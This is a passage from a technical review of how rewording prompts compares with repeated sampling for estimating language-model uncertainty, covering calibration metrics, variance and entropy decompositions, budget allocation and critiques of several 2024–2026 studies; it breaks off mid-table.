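Yang and colleagues conclude that rewording works as well as access to the logits. For each of the nine pairs of model and dataset, they compared the token probabilities with the rewording method that had the best Brier score. Rewording had the higher AUROC in all nine pairs and the lower ECE in eight, but it also lowered accuracy in eight. The token probabilities had the better Brier score in seven, even though the rewording method was chosen after the results were known.

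The best greedy vote had a better Brier score than top-k sampling from the original wording in four of the nine pairs and a worse one in five. Adding rewriting to top-k sampling did not reliably help either. The best of the four rewriting methods improved the Brier score in three of the nine pairs. For Llama-2-13B, all four methods lowered AUROC on all three datasets.

They also compared the greedy vote with an estimate that used written reasoning. The reasoning estimate had better Brier scores for Mistral-7B on every dataset, but the greedy vote had better scores for both Llama models.

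### Why the fall in accuracy matters

Adding "reword" to top-k sampling raised Mistral-7B's AUROC on ARC-Challenge from 0.600 to 0.864, but it also cut accuracy from 0.746 to 0.547. The two AUROC values describe different sets of answers, one about 25% wrong and the other about 45% wrong. If rewording creates new mistakes that are easy to detect, AUROC rises even when the score is no better at detecting the original ones.

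Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 1 and gets 75 right. Its AUROC is 0.5. Bad rewordings then turn 20 of the right answers into wrong ones with confidence 0.4, and nothing else changes. AUROC rises to 0.72 because the lower confidence flags the 20 new mistakes, even though the model now gets only 55 questions right and the original 25 mistakes still have confidence 1.

The Brier score reflects such losses. On Yang and colleagues' scale, it rose from 0.511 to 0.543 with "reword" but fell to 0.485 with the gentler "rephrase" method, which also raised AUROC to 0.820. So at least some rewriting helped Mistral-7B on this dataset, although accuracy still fell by more than ten percentage points.

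Rewording also doesn't explain all of the AUROC gain. Token probabilities for the original question reached 0.741, compared with 0.600 for top-k sampling. Sampling probably did worse because the model put nearly all its probability on one answer to most questions, so the answers in a small sample were almost always the same.

A fairer test would keep the model's answers to the original wording and use the rewordings only to score those answers. This would show whether rewording reveals mistakes the model makes even without it.

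### Do the results fit the logistic model?

The proof can't explain why AUROC rises. If every question has the same noise scale and the noise is centred on the original margin, the share is a flattened or sharpened version of the model's probability. The questions stay in the same order, so AUROC can't change when there are two possible answers and many rewordings. A consistent gain over the token probabilities therefore means that at least one assumption fails, unless the gain comes entirely from having four answer options.

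The accuracy results suggest that the noise from rewording isn't centred on the original margin. If it were, A would keep the majority whenever the original greedy answer was A, and a large enough vote would be as accurate as the original question. Yang and colleagues found lower accuracy in 34 of their 36 combinations of model, dataset and rewriting method. Small votes can go wrong by chance, but such errors should become rarer as rewordings are added, and accuracy instead dropped slightly. For some questions, then, the rewordings on average moved the model towards a different answer.

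Changes elsewhere in a prompt can shift the answers to many questions in the same direction. In another of Ali's tests, five worked examples preceded every question, and each pass used a different set. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from the examples. This kind of shift would not average out across questions that share a prompt.

Yang and colleagues used 100 rewordings per question and found that the noise was close to logistic for Mistral-7B with "expansion" on ARC-Challenge. But the results for that combination don't fit logistic noise with a scale of 1 centred on the original margin. The token probabilities must have been close to 1 for most answers, because their Brier score was almost the same as that of a constant confidence of 1. Yet the average share from rewording was at most 0.735, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. For a question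 with a probability of 0.99, a share of 0.735 would require a scale of 4.5 if the noise stayed centred on the original margin. The centre may have moved instead, or the scale and centre may both have differed.

Yang and colleagues accept that the noise scale is generally unknown. They set the temperature of the model that wrote the rewordings, usually choosing the value that best balanced accuracy and calibration. A higher temperature produces more varied rewordings, so temperature partly determines the noise scale. Without labelled questions, a user would not know which temperature to pick.

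The assumption that rewording noise has the same scale for every question is harder to test. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 on two questions, but the noise has scale 0.5 on the first and 2 on the second. The share of greedy votes for A then tends to 0.99 on the first and 0.75 on the second. If models also tend to get wording-sensitive questions wrong, this difference would improve the ranking in a way that the token probability can't, because it is 0.9 for both questions.

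In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that read both images and text whether each input in two benchmarks was safe or unsafe, using 15 versions of the instruction. For each version, they took the probability of "unsafe" from the first token, counting only the two labels. The standard deviation of this probability across the 15 versions averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. On both benchmarks, all seven models made more mistakes on the inputs whose probabilities varied most than on those whose probabilities varied least.

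This doesn't show that the noise scale differs between inputs. The same shift in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1. With logistic noise of scale 1, the standard deviation would be 0.29 for an input with *p* = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.9 and 0.09 at 0.99. So even if the scale were constant, answers would vary more for inputs with *p* near 0.5, and the models would make more mistakes on them. But no value of *p* gives more than 0.29 at scale 1, so an average of 0.30 suggests a larger scale for at least one of the models.

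The same difficulty affects *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), in which models labelled texts under 64 versions of a prompt. The labels generally varied more on texts where three human coders disagreed, although the strength and direction of the relationship differed between models. Such texts may have small margins, large wording effects or both. Telling these apart would require measuring the log-odds for each wording.

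### When a rewording changes the question

The proof also assumes that every rewording keeps the question's meaning, but some rewordings in the experiments changed it. One test question was "What part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food?", and the right option was saliva in the mouth. Mistral-7B expanded the question to which organ or region starts the process "through enzyme secretion". Two of the wrong options mention enzymes, but the right one doesn't. Llama-2-13B dropped "first" and changed the question to which part has the most significant influence on breaking down food. A model that changes its answer to the stomach or the small intestine may be answering the new question correctly.

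The instructions for rewriting made such changes more likely. Their sample "paraphrase" turned a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands into one about how to produce heat and which part of the skin works best. The rewriting model also received each test question without its answer options, so it couldn't check the new version against them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewordings may have completely destroyed the meaning, and suggest this as a reason for the fall in accuracy.

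Of the four methods, "expansion" adds the most to the question, yet it had the best average AUROC. The published scores don't show whether it exposed real uncertainty or created mistakes that were easy to detect.

Later studies filtered their rewordings and asked people to check them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) filters rewordings using language-model judges and a separate test of whether each version implies the other. Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of versions from four datasets of maths and factual questions. They agreed with the filter on more than 92% of pairs in every dataset, and on at least 95% in three of the four. Answers remained unstable under stricter filters, including one that kept a rewording only if every judge accepted it. Changes of meaning are therefore unlikely to explain all of the instability.

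*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports agreement of 96.9% to 98.0% on 1,072 pairs. Its pair counts for three datasets match those in *Same Question, Different Answers*, so the two papers' checks probably overlap. Both figures measure how often people agree with the filter, not how often two people agree with each other.

Even a good filter will accept some rewordings that change the question's meaning. If 3% of accepted rewordings change it, independently of one another, about 26% of questions with ten rewordings will have at least one bad version. One bad version can move the vote share by at most a tenth, but that is enough to break a unanimous vote and make the model look unsure.

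### Confidence in a fixed answer

Rewording can also change a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* measured this by keeping the question fixed and varying only the instruction, using ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". It used greedy decoding and compared confidence only between answers that had the same meaning as the answer to the default prompt. It tested 11 language models and ten methods of estimating confidence, none of them based on agreement between answers.

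Most methods were stable. On a set of science questions, the average standard deviation across the instructions was 0.06 for the probability of the answer text and 0.01 for the confidence the model stated in words. But stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly stable. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.64 on these questions. The comparison also left out instructions that changed the answer, which are the cases where wording mattered most.

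Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a much larger effect. They took short answers from five open models on four datasets and scored each answer after different prompts, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The prompt that originally produced the answers had asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The scores averaged 0.732 after that prompt and 0.149 after the bare question.

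The change also improved the ranking. Average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, and it rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. A simple temperature adjustment couldn't do this, since it would leave the order of the scores unchanged.

Most of the shift came from the instruction, and an instruction to give only a short guess, with no request for a probability, produced much of it. This suggests that a chat model may tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a short answer such as "Paris" has a low probability even if the model would go on to name Paris. All ten instructions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* asked for a concise answer, which may be why its scores changed so little. A vote that groups answers by meaning avoids this problem.

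Kim and Kang also compared answers from two prompts, the bare question and one that asked for a guess and a probability. The two sets of answers had almost equal scores when scored after the bare question. When scored after the other prompt, the answers it had produced scored 0.187 higher on average than those from the bare question. So when a researcher takes an answer from one wording and measures its probability under another, the score may partly reflect which wording produced the answer.

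Rewording a question can also change a model's stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 how likely each of 99 trivia answers was to be correct. They then asked about the same answers in two other ways, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

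The study is small, with fewer than ten wrong answers per model. For Claude, it also can't separate the effect of wording from chance, because the researchers couldn't set the temperature. They ran DeepSeek at temperature 0, so changes in its answers are better evidence of a wording effect.

### What averaging over wordings improves

Weng and colleagues tested whether averaging the 15 scores for an input gives a better probability than using a single score. They measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability given to the correct label. Lower NLL is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply.

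The NLL of the averaged probability can't be higher than the average of the prompts' separate NLLs. If four wordings give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their separate NLLs average 0.65, but the NLL of their average probability, 0.7, is 0.36. Averaging isn't guaranteed to beat the best single prompt, and in this example it doesn't, since a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of 0.11. Across seven models and two benchmarks, however, it beat the best prompt in 13 of 14 cases, even when the researchers used the correct labels to find that prompt. The best prompt for a whole benchmark still makes confident mistakes on some inputs, and averaging it with other prompts can make those mistakes less confident.

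Much of the gain seems to come from reducing overconfidence. For a middling prompt, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Averaging moved the scores towards the middle, as the noise model predicts. But on the second benchmark, the averaged scores still had a worse NLL than a constant guess for five of the seven models.

Labelled examples make it possible to correct overconfidence without asking every question 15 times. Weng and colleagues used labels from the first benchmark to choose a single prompt and fit a correction to its scores. On new inputs from that benchmark, this method beat a similarly corrected average for all seven models. On the second benchmark, with no further fitting, the corrected average did better for six of the seven.

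## How can variation from wording be separated from variation from sampling?

Suppose someone picks one of the four wordings in the constructed example at random, draws one answer at temperature 1, and records 1 for A and 0 for B. Over many repetitions, the records average 0.70. The variance of a record that can only be 0 or 1 is its average times one minus its average, or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Part of that variance comes from the choice of wording and part from the random draw.

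The law of total variance splits it exactly. If $p_i$ is the probability of A under wording *i*, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over wordings, then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] + \text{Var}(p_i)$$

The first term on the right is the within-wording variance, the variation that remains when the prompt is fixed. The second is the between-wording variance. The first term expands to $\bar{p} - \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$ and the second to $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] - \bar{p}^2$, so the $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$ terms cancel and the sum is $\bar{p} - \bar{p}^2$.

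In the example, $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.09 under every wording, whether $p_i$ is 0.9 or 0.1. Three of the probabilities are 0.2 above the average and one is 0.6 below it, so the between-wording variance is (3 × 0.04 + 0.36)/4 = 0.12. The total variance is 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, and wording accounts for 57% of it.

The average alone doesn't show how much variation comes from wording and how much from sampling. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, give an example with two models that judge the better of two answers, A and B. Both choose A half the time overall. The first model is equally likely to choose A or B under every wording, while the second always chooses A under half the wordings and B under the rest. The total variance is 0.25 for both, but it all comes from sampling within each wording for the first model and from differences between wordings for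 the second.

### The entropy version

Many researchers measure uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. For two answers, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when both are equally likely. It splits in the same way:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}[H(p_i)] + I(\text{answer};\, \text{wording})$$

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the wording. It measures how much learning the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, and it is zero if every wording gives the same probabilities.

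In the example, this splits the total entropy of 0.88 bits into 0.47 bits from sampling and 0.41 bits from wording. Wording accounts for 47% of the entropy but 57% of the variance, so a reported share is hard to interpret unless the report names the measure.

### The split depends on temperature

Changing the temperature moves variance from one term to the other, even though the model stays the same. In the example, the split changes as follows:

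| Temperature | Within-wording variance | Between-wording variance | Share from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.047 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.120 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.178 | 94% |
| near 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 100% |

At a low temperature, each wording nearly always produces its own favourite answer. Repeated samples then agree, but the wordings disagree more sharply.

Feng and colleagues found the same effect when they used Qwen3.6-27B as a judge. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the variation between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised the variation between wordings from 0.011 to 0.054. (When there are only two possible verdicts, their measure is twice the variance used here.) Variation from the order of the candidates also rose, from 0.055 to 0.178. Repeated calls alone would have made the judge look much more reliable.

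### How to divide a fixed number of calls

Now suppose that a researcher draws wordings at random from a large population, in which three-quarters give A a probability of 0.9 and one-quarter give it 0.1. The researcher uses $n_p$ wordings, draws $n_s$ samples from each, and averages all the answers. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n_p} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n_p n_s}$$

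The share of A answers from one wording varies because wordings differ in their probability $p_i$ of producing A, which contributes $\text{Var}(p_i)$ to the variance, and because only $n_s$ answers are sampled, which contributes $\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]/n_s$. Averaging over $n_p$ independent wordings divides both contributions by $n_p$. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for another quantity averaged over prompts and responses.

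With 12 calls, the possible designs include these:

| Wordings × samples | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.120 | 0.0075 | 0.36 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.060 | 0.0075 | 0.26 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.030 | 0.0075 | 0.19 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.020 | 0.0075 | 0.17 |
| 12 × 1 | 0.010 | 0.0075 | 0.13 |

The sampling term depends only on the total number of calls, so it is the same in every row. The wording term shrinks as wordings are added. One sample per wording therefore gives the most accurate average if wording affects the answers at all. Extra samples from a single wording hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard deviation of 0.35. This assumes that new wordings take no effort to produce and keep the question's meaning.

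The estimate's error also depends on whether the wordings are a sample from a larger set or all the wordings of interest. If the researcher wants only the average over the four listed wordings, asking each one three times leaves no error from wording, and the estimate's standard deviation is 0.09 instead of 0.19. The estimate then applies only to those four wordings.

### Why separating the sources takes at least two samples per wording

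Drawing one answer from each of 12 random wordings is the best design for estimating the average, but it can't separate variation due to wording from variation due to sampling. Each answer has a 70% chance of being A whether the probability differs between wordings or is 0.7 for all of them, so the data would look the same either way. The researcher can estimate only the total variance, 0.21.

Sampling at least some wordings more than once separates the two sources of variation. In the example, two samples from the same wording agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while two samples from different randomly chosen wordings agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Half the difference between these rates, 0.12, is the between-wording variance. If wording had no effect, the two rates would be equal.

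A more obvious method, taking the variance across wordings of the share of A answers, overstates the effect of wording because the shares would differ by chance even if the probabilities didn't. The expected result is $\text{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]/n_s$. In the example, with three samples per wording, this is 0.15, while the true variance is 0.12.

Feng and colleagues measured how much this matters. As a control, they gave Qwen the same prompt under several labels, as though the copies were different wordings. With two calls for each label and each order of the candidates, the simple method put the effect of wording at 0.041, although the true effect was zero. A corrected estimate, based on agreement between separate calls, was −0.005. (Chance can push a corrected estimate slightly below zero.)

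The correction also reversed a comparison between models. With four calls per combination, the simple method made Qwen3.6 look more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (0.025 against 0.019), but the corrected figures were 0.005 and 0.018. In the temperature experiment, the effect of wording rose nearly fivefold, but sampling noise fell by about the same amount, so the simple method gave 0.055 at both temperatures.

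Six wordings with two samples each is a reasonable compromise for 12 calls. Its standard deviation is 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the best design, but it allows researchers to separate wording variation from sampling variation. The separation would be rough for any single question, so researchers usually average it over many questions.

### A test with a fixed budget

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested different ways of dividing 6 or 12 model calls per question between paraphrases and repeated samples. They used 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a question about who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister, for example, they generated several paraphrases and sampled answers to each. They ran each experiment five times and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade the answers.

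The answers were free text, so the researchers could not count votes for A and B. They represented each answer as a vector, with similar answers close together, and added up the variance over the dimensions. Like the variance above, this total has two parts. One is the variance among answers to the same paraphrase, averaged over paraphrases, and the other is the variance between the paraphrases' average vectors. This method can measure how similar two answers are in meaning, whereas counting votes requires classing them as either the same or different.

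They used the total variance as an uncertainty score, with these results for GPT-3.5 at temperature 1:

| Paraphrases × samples | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

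Cox and colleagues call these figures "calibration", but AUROC measures only ranking.

Spreading the calls over more paraphrases improved the ranking, as expected from the error formula, and six calls on six paraphrases did about as well as twelve calls on one. On TriviaQA, six paraphrases did slightly worse than four, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The experiments did not include twelve paraphrases with one sample each.

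They also report that paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, whereas changing the temperature improved AUROC only when it also reduced accuracy. But their baseline used a randomly chosen paraphrase, not the original question. If paraphrasing made the questions harder to answer, accuracy would fall on both sides of the comparison. Yang and colleagues compared rewordings with the original questions and usually found a loss of accuracy.

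Cox and colleagues justify averaging over paraphrases with a theorem from ergodic theory, which deals with the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. The ordinary law of large numbers gives the same result, that the average over many random wordings approaches the average over all of them. Cox and colleagues also assume that the model's uncertainty about a question is the equally weighted average over its wordings, which neither theorem establishes.

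### Are chat models more sensitive to wording?

Cox and colleagues also measured what share of the total variance came from paraphrasing, which they call the prompt sensitivity ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \varepsilon}{U_t + 2\varepsilon}$$

Here $U_e$ is the variance between paraphrases, $U_t$ is the total variance, and ε is 0.0001, which prevents division by zero. They compared the ratio with a baseline of $1/n_s$ rather than subtracting sampling noise from $U_e$. Even if wording has no effect, an average of $n_s$ answers varies by chance, with $1/n_s$ of the variance of a single answer.

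They computed the ratio for two versions of Llama 2 7B, the base model and the chat model made from it by post-training. These are the results in percent, for 12 calls per question:

| Paraphrases × samples | Baseline | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
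| 4 × 3 | 33.3 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 43.9 |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 54.6 |

The chat model's ratio is higher in every comparison. Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording and suggest that post-training may make a model overfit to particular phrasings.

The ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If all 12 answers to a question agree, both variances are zero and the formula gives ε/2ε, or 50%. The question then counts as highly sensitive to wording, even though wording made no difference to the answers. If wording never mattered, half the questions got unanimous answers, and the other half had the baseline ratio, the average ratios for the four designs would be 33%, 38%, 42% and 50%, close to the base model's results on TriviaQA.

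A chat model that gave unanimous answers more often would therefore get a higher ratio without being more sensitive to wording. The table fits this explanation. On TriviaQA, the gap between the two models shrinks from 4.0 points with six samples per paraphrase to 0.7 with two. A real difference in sensitivity should shrink it only to about 2.4, while a difference in unanimous answers alone should shrink it to zero, because the baseline with two samples is also 50%. On Natural Questions, the gap falls from 6.6 points to 1.2, while a real difference would leave about 4.0. This explanation assumes that the researchers computed the ratio for each question and then averaged, since they would normally need ε only in that case.

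The AUROC results don't have this problem. Going from one paraphrase to six, with 12 calls in total, raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model's AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.881 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.779 on Natural Questions. So rewording added useful information for the chat model but almost none for the base model.

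The experiments used Llama 2, from 2023, and a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, so they don't show how current models would behave. The Llama tests also used a temperature of 0.6, which gives wording a larger share of the variance than a temperature of 1 would.

### Epistemic or aleatoric?

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, so more knowledge could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that more knowledge of the subject would not remove. Cox and colleagues call variation between answers to different paraphrases epistemic, and variation between repeated answers to the same paraphrase aleatoric.

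In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the entropy formula above but swap the labels. They call variation between versions of a question aleatoric and treat the entropy that remains within each version as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that this use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional definition.

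The labels differ partly because the versions of the question differ. Hou and colleagues start with questions such as "Who is the president of this country?" and add clarifications, for example that "this country" means the United States. A clarification adds information and can change the right answer, while a paraphrase should do neither. Even a model that knew every president would answer differently under different clarifications, but it would have no reason to change its answer between paraphrases of a clear question.

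Suppose that under every paraphrase of the question about the president, a model names the American president half the time and the French president half the time. The total variance is 0.25, all of it within wordings. If the paraphrases are replaced with two clarifications, one for each country, and the model always names the right president, all of the variance is between versions. The model hasn't changed, but a researcher who applied the labels of Cox and colleagues to both sets would call the variation aleatoric in the first case and epistemic in the second.

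Hou and colleagues tested whether variation in answers between clarifications could identify ambiguous questions. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, this method had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of answers to the original question. Using the dataset's own clarifications raised the method's AUROC to 0.898, which means that much of the remaining error came from poor clarifications.

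In another experiment, however, their versions were paraphrases, written by a language model. The aim was to detect wrong answers to Natural Questions and to the maths problems in GSM8K. On Natural Questions, the total entropy had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for the original wording alone. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.897 and 0.882. The labels didn't affect these results, because the test used only the total. But the procedure was close to that of Cox and colleagues, who would have given the between-wording part the opposite label.

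A paraphrase can also clarify a question by accident. In one GSM8K problem, John spends 6 hours boating, 3 hours swimming and 6 hours watching shows. The solver must work out how many hours he spent sightseeing, given that "this" was 30% of his time and sightseeing was 40%. If "this" means only the shows, the answer is 8 hours, but if it means all three activities, the answer is 20. When a paraphrase settles the meaning of "this", differences between the model's answers to the two wordings may come from the change in the question as well as from the model.

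One way to separate the two effects is to add a level to the decomposition. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, split the variance of a model's responses into a part due to what the user wants, a part due to how the user phrases it, and a remainder. They rephrase prompts by translating them through several languages and back into English. They count a clarification that specifies a different country as a change in what the user wants, and a paraphrase as a change in phrasing only.

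Other researchers use the labels differently. Taparia and colleagues call variation across paraphrases "input ambiguity". They warn that their components don't add up to a total, because an ambiguous prompt can also increase the variation between samples from that prompt. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) describes randomness from prompting as aleatoric, but calls the division into two kinds too crude for language models.

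The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the analyst holds fixed. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap when measured on one feature. The overlap looks like irreducible randomness until someone measures a second feature that separates them. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, drop the distinction and ask analysts to state which parts of the process they fix and which they vary. The labels "between-wording" and "within-wording" describe variation in this way without implying anything about the model's belief, which needs a separate argument.

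### How much variation comes from wording in practice?

The same decomposition is common in educational testing, where a pupil's mark can depend on the questions, the examiner and the day. Generalizability theory splits measurement error into these kinds of sources. Researchers run a pilot study to estimate the variance from each source, then use those estimates to predict the error of other designs. The calculation for 12 calls is a simple case of this.

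In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied the theory to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge and reasoning. Wording had little effect, with average accuracy ranging from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. The three terms that involve the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score, while differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2%.

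Messing left out a fifth version of the prompt because it changed the answer format. It didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. If those responses counted as wrong, prompts would account for 70% of the variation. One badly chosen prompt can therefore determine whether wording appears to have a trivial or dominant effect. Setting a rule in advance for which prompts to accept makes such an exclusion easier to defend.

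In a second application, Messing had three models judge whether responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, were safe. This is a matter of judgement rather than a factual question with an answer key. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report much larger shares. They took eight benchmarks, mostly of factual knowledge and reasoning, changed the questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and recorded whether each answer was correct. For most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance in correctness came from differences between versions of the same question, and the rest from differences between questions. The share from rewording was lower for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but still above about 25%.

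Romanou and colleagues point out that these figures are upper limits on the effect of wording. They ran each version only once, so any sampling noise counts as an effect of wording. For the constructed question at temperature 1, their method would attribute the whole 0.21 to wording, although only 0.12 comes from it. The overstatement should be smaller for Claude, which they ran at temperature 0.

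Most of their changes also weren't paraphrases. The changes included typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant context. Paraphrasing caused the smallest drop in accuracy of the four groups of changes for six of the eight models in their main comparison. For Claude Opus 4.5, the largest drop from paraphrasing averaged 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for changes such as typos. GPT-5 was an exception, with an average drop of 5.7 points from paraphrasing.

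On MMLU, *Brittlebench* attributes more than half of the variance to prompts, while Messing attributes 2.7%. The two figures measure different things. Messing's is a share of the variance of an average score over 200 questions, four prompts and eight repeats. A prompt that makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right may barely change that average but adds a lot to the variance of individual answers. Messing also kept the questions fixed and reworded only the surrounding prompt. The variance of individual answers is the relevant quantity for the confidence of a single answer, but *Brittlebench* doesn't isolate the part that comes from paraphrasing.

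Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten value-survey questions without a correct answer, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across ten random seeds to the standard deviation across 30 system prompts, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases they could measure (42%), meaning that the combined variation from sampling and prompts was larger than the typical difference between models.

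The prompts varied the tone and the identity the model should adopt, from "a typical person" to "a world citizen", but kept the survey question the same. Some of the resulting variation may be appropriate, since a world citizen might reasonably answer a question about national pride differently from a typical person.

The ratio isn't a variance share, and its two parts were measured under different conditions. For the open-weight models, Nguyen and Ahmad measured variation between seeds at temperature 1 and variation between prompts at temperature 0. Doing the same in the constructed example would combine a within-wording variance of 0.09 with a between-wording variance of 0.19. Their sum, 0.28, exceeds 0.25, the largest variance possible for a choice between two answers. Measuring at temperature 0 can also miss a lot of variation. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5-3B's answers about the importance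 of God had a standard deviation of 0.97 across seeds at temperature 1, but the model gave the same answer to all 30 prompts at temperature 0.

The shares also depend on which property of the output researchers score. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and sampling 34%.

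## Do the two estimates agree on the same questions?

Because a variance share is an average over many questions, it can't be used to determine whether the questions that look uncertain under repeated sampling also look uncertain under rewording. The direct test would be to compute both estimates for each question and correlate them, but no one appears to have published such a correlation. Existing studies instead examine particular kinds of error or use one form of uncertainty to predict the other. They find some overlap and many exceptions.

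### How much disagreement comes from chance

Two estimates of the same probability will differ even if wording has no effect. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.7 under every wording, and each estimate uses ten random answers. The standard deviation of the difference between the estimates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.20$$

The two estimates differ by at least 0.2 in 46% of such pairs and by at least 0.3 in 22%. So if resampling gives 0.8 and rewording gives 0.5, that is only weak evidence that wording matters for the question.

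Chance also lowers the correlation across questions. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between questions rather than from measurement error. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

A true correlation of 0.9 therefore appears as 0.54 when both reliabilities are 0.6. Ten calls can easily give a reliability that low. For example, suppose that for each estimate, the true values average 0.64 across questions with a standard deviation of 0.17:

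| Calls per estimate | Standard deviation of the difference at 0.7 | Reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Researchers can measure each estimate's reliability by computing it twice from separate calls and correlating the results. They can then correct the observed correlation between the two estimates for unreliability by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The corrected correlation is uncertain, especially when most questions get nearly the same score, because the observed correlation and the reliabilities are then small and noisy.

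Even without measurement error, the correlation would be below 1 if wording affects the model's probability. Suppose the average probability over a question's wordings has a variance of 0.03 across questions, and the probabilities under individual wordings have a variance of 0.02 around that average. The probability under one random wording then correlates with the average at √(0.03/0.05), or 0.77.

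A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two estimates match. If rewording gave 0.7 wherever repeated sampling gave 0.9, and 0.6 wherever repeated sampling gave 0.7, the correlation would be perfect, but a user with a threshold of 0.8 would make different decisions depending on which estimate they used.

### Four patterns

A model's answer to a question can be stable or unstable under repeated sampling, and stable or unstable under rewording. The table gives a constructed example of each combination, with two possible answers, A and B, and ten rewordings.

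| Pattern | Probability of A | Share of A in many samples from the original | Greedy answers to the rewordings |
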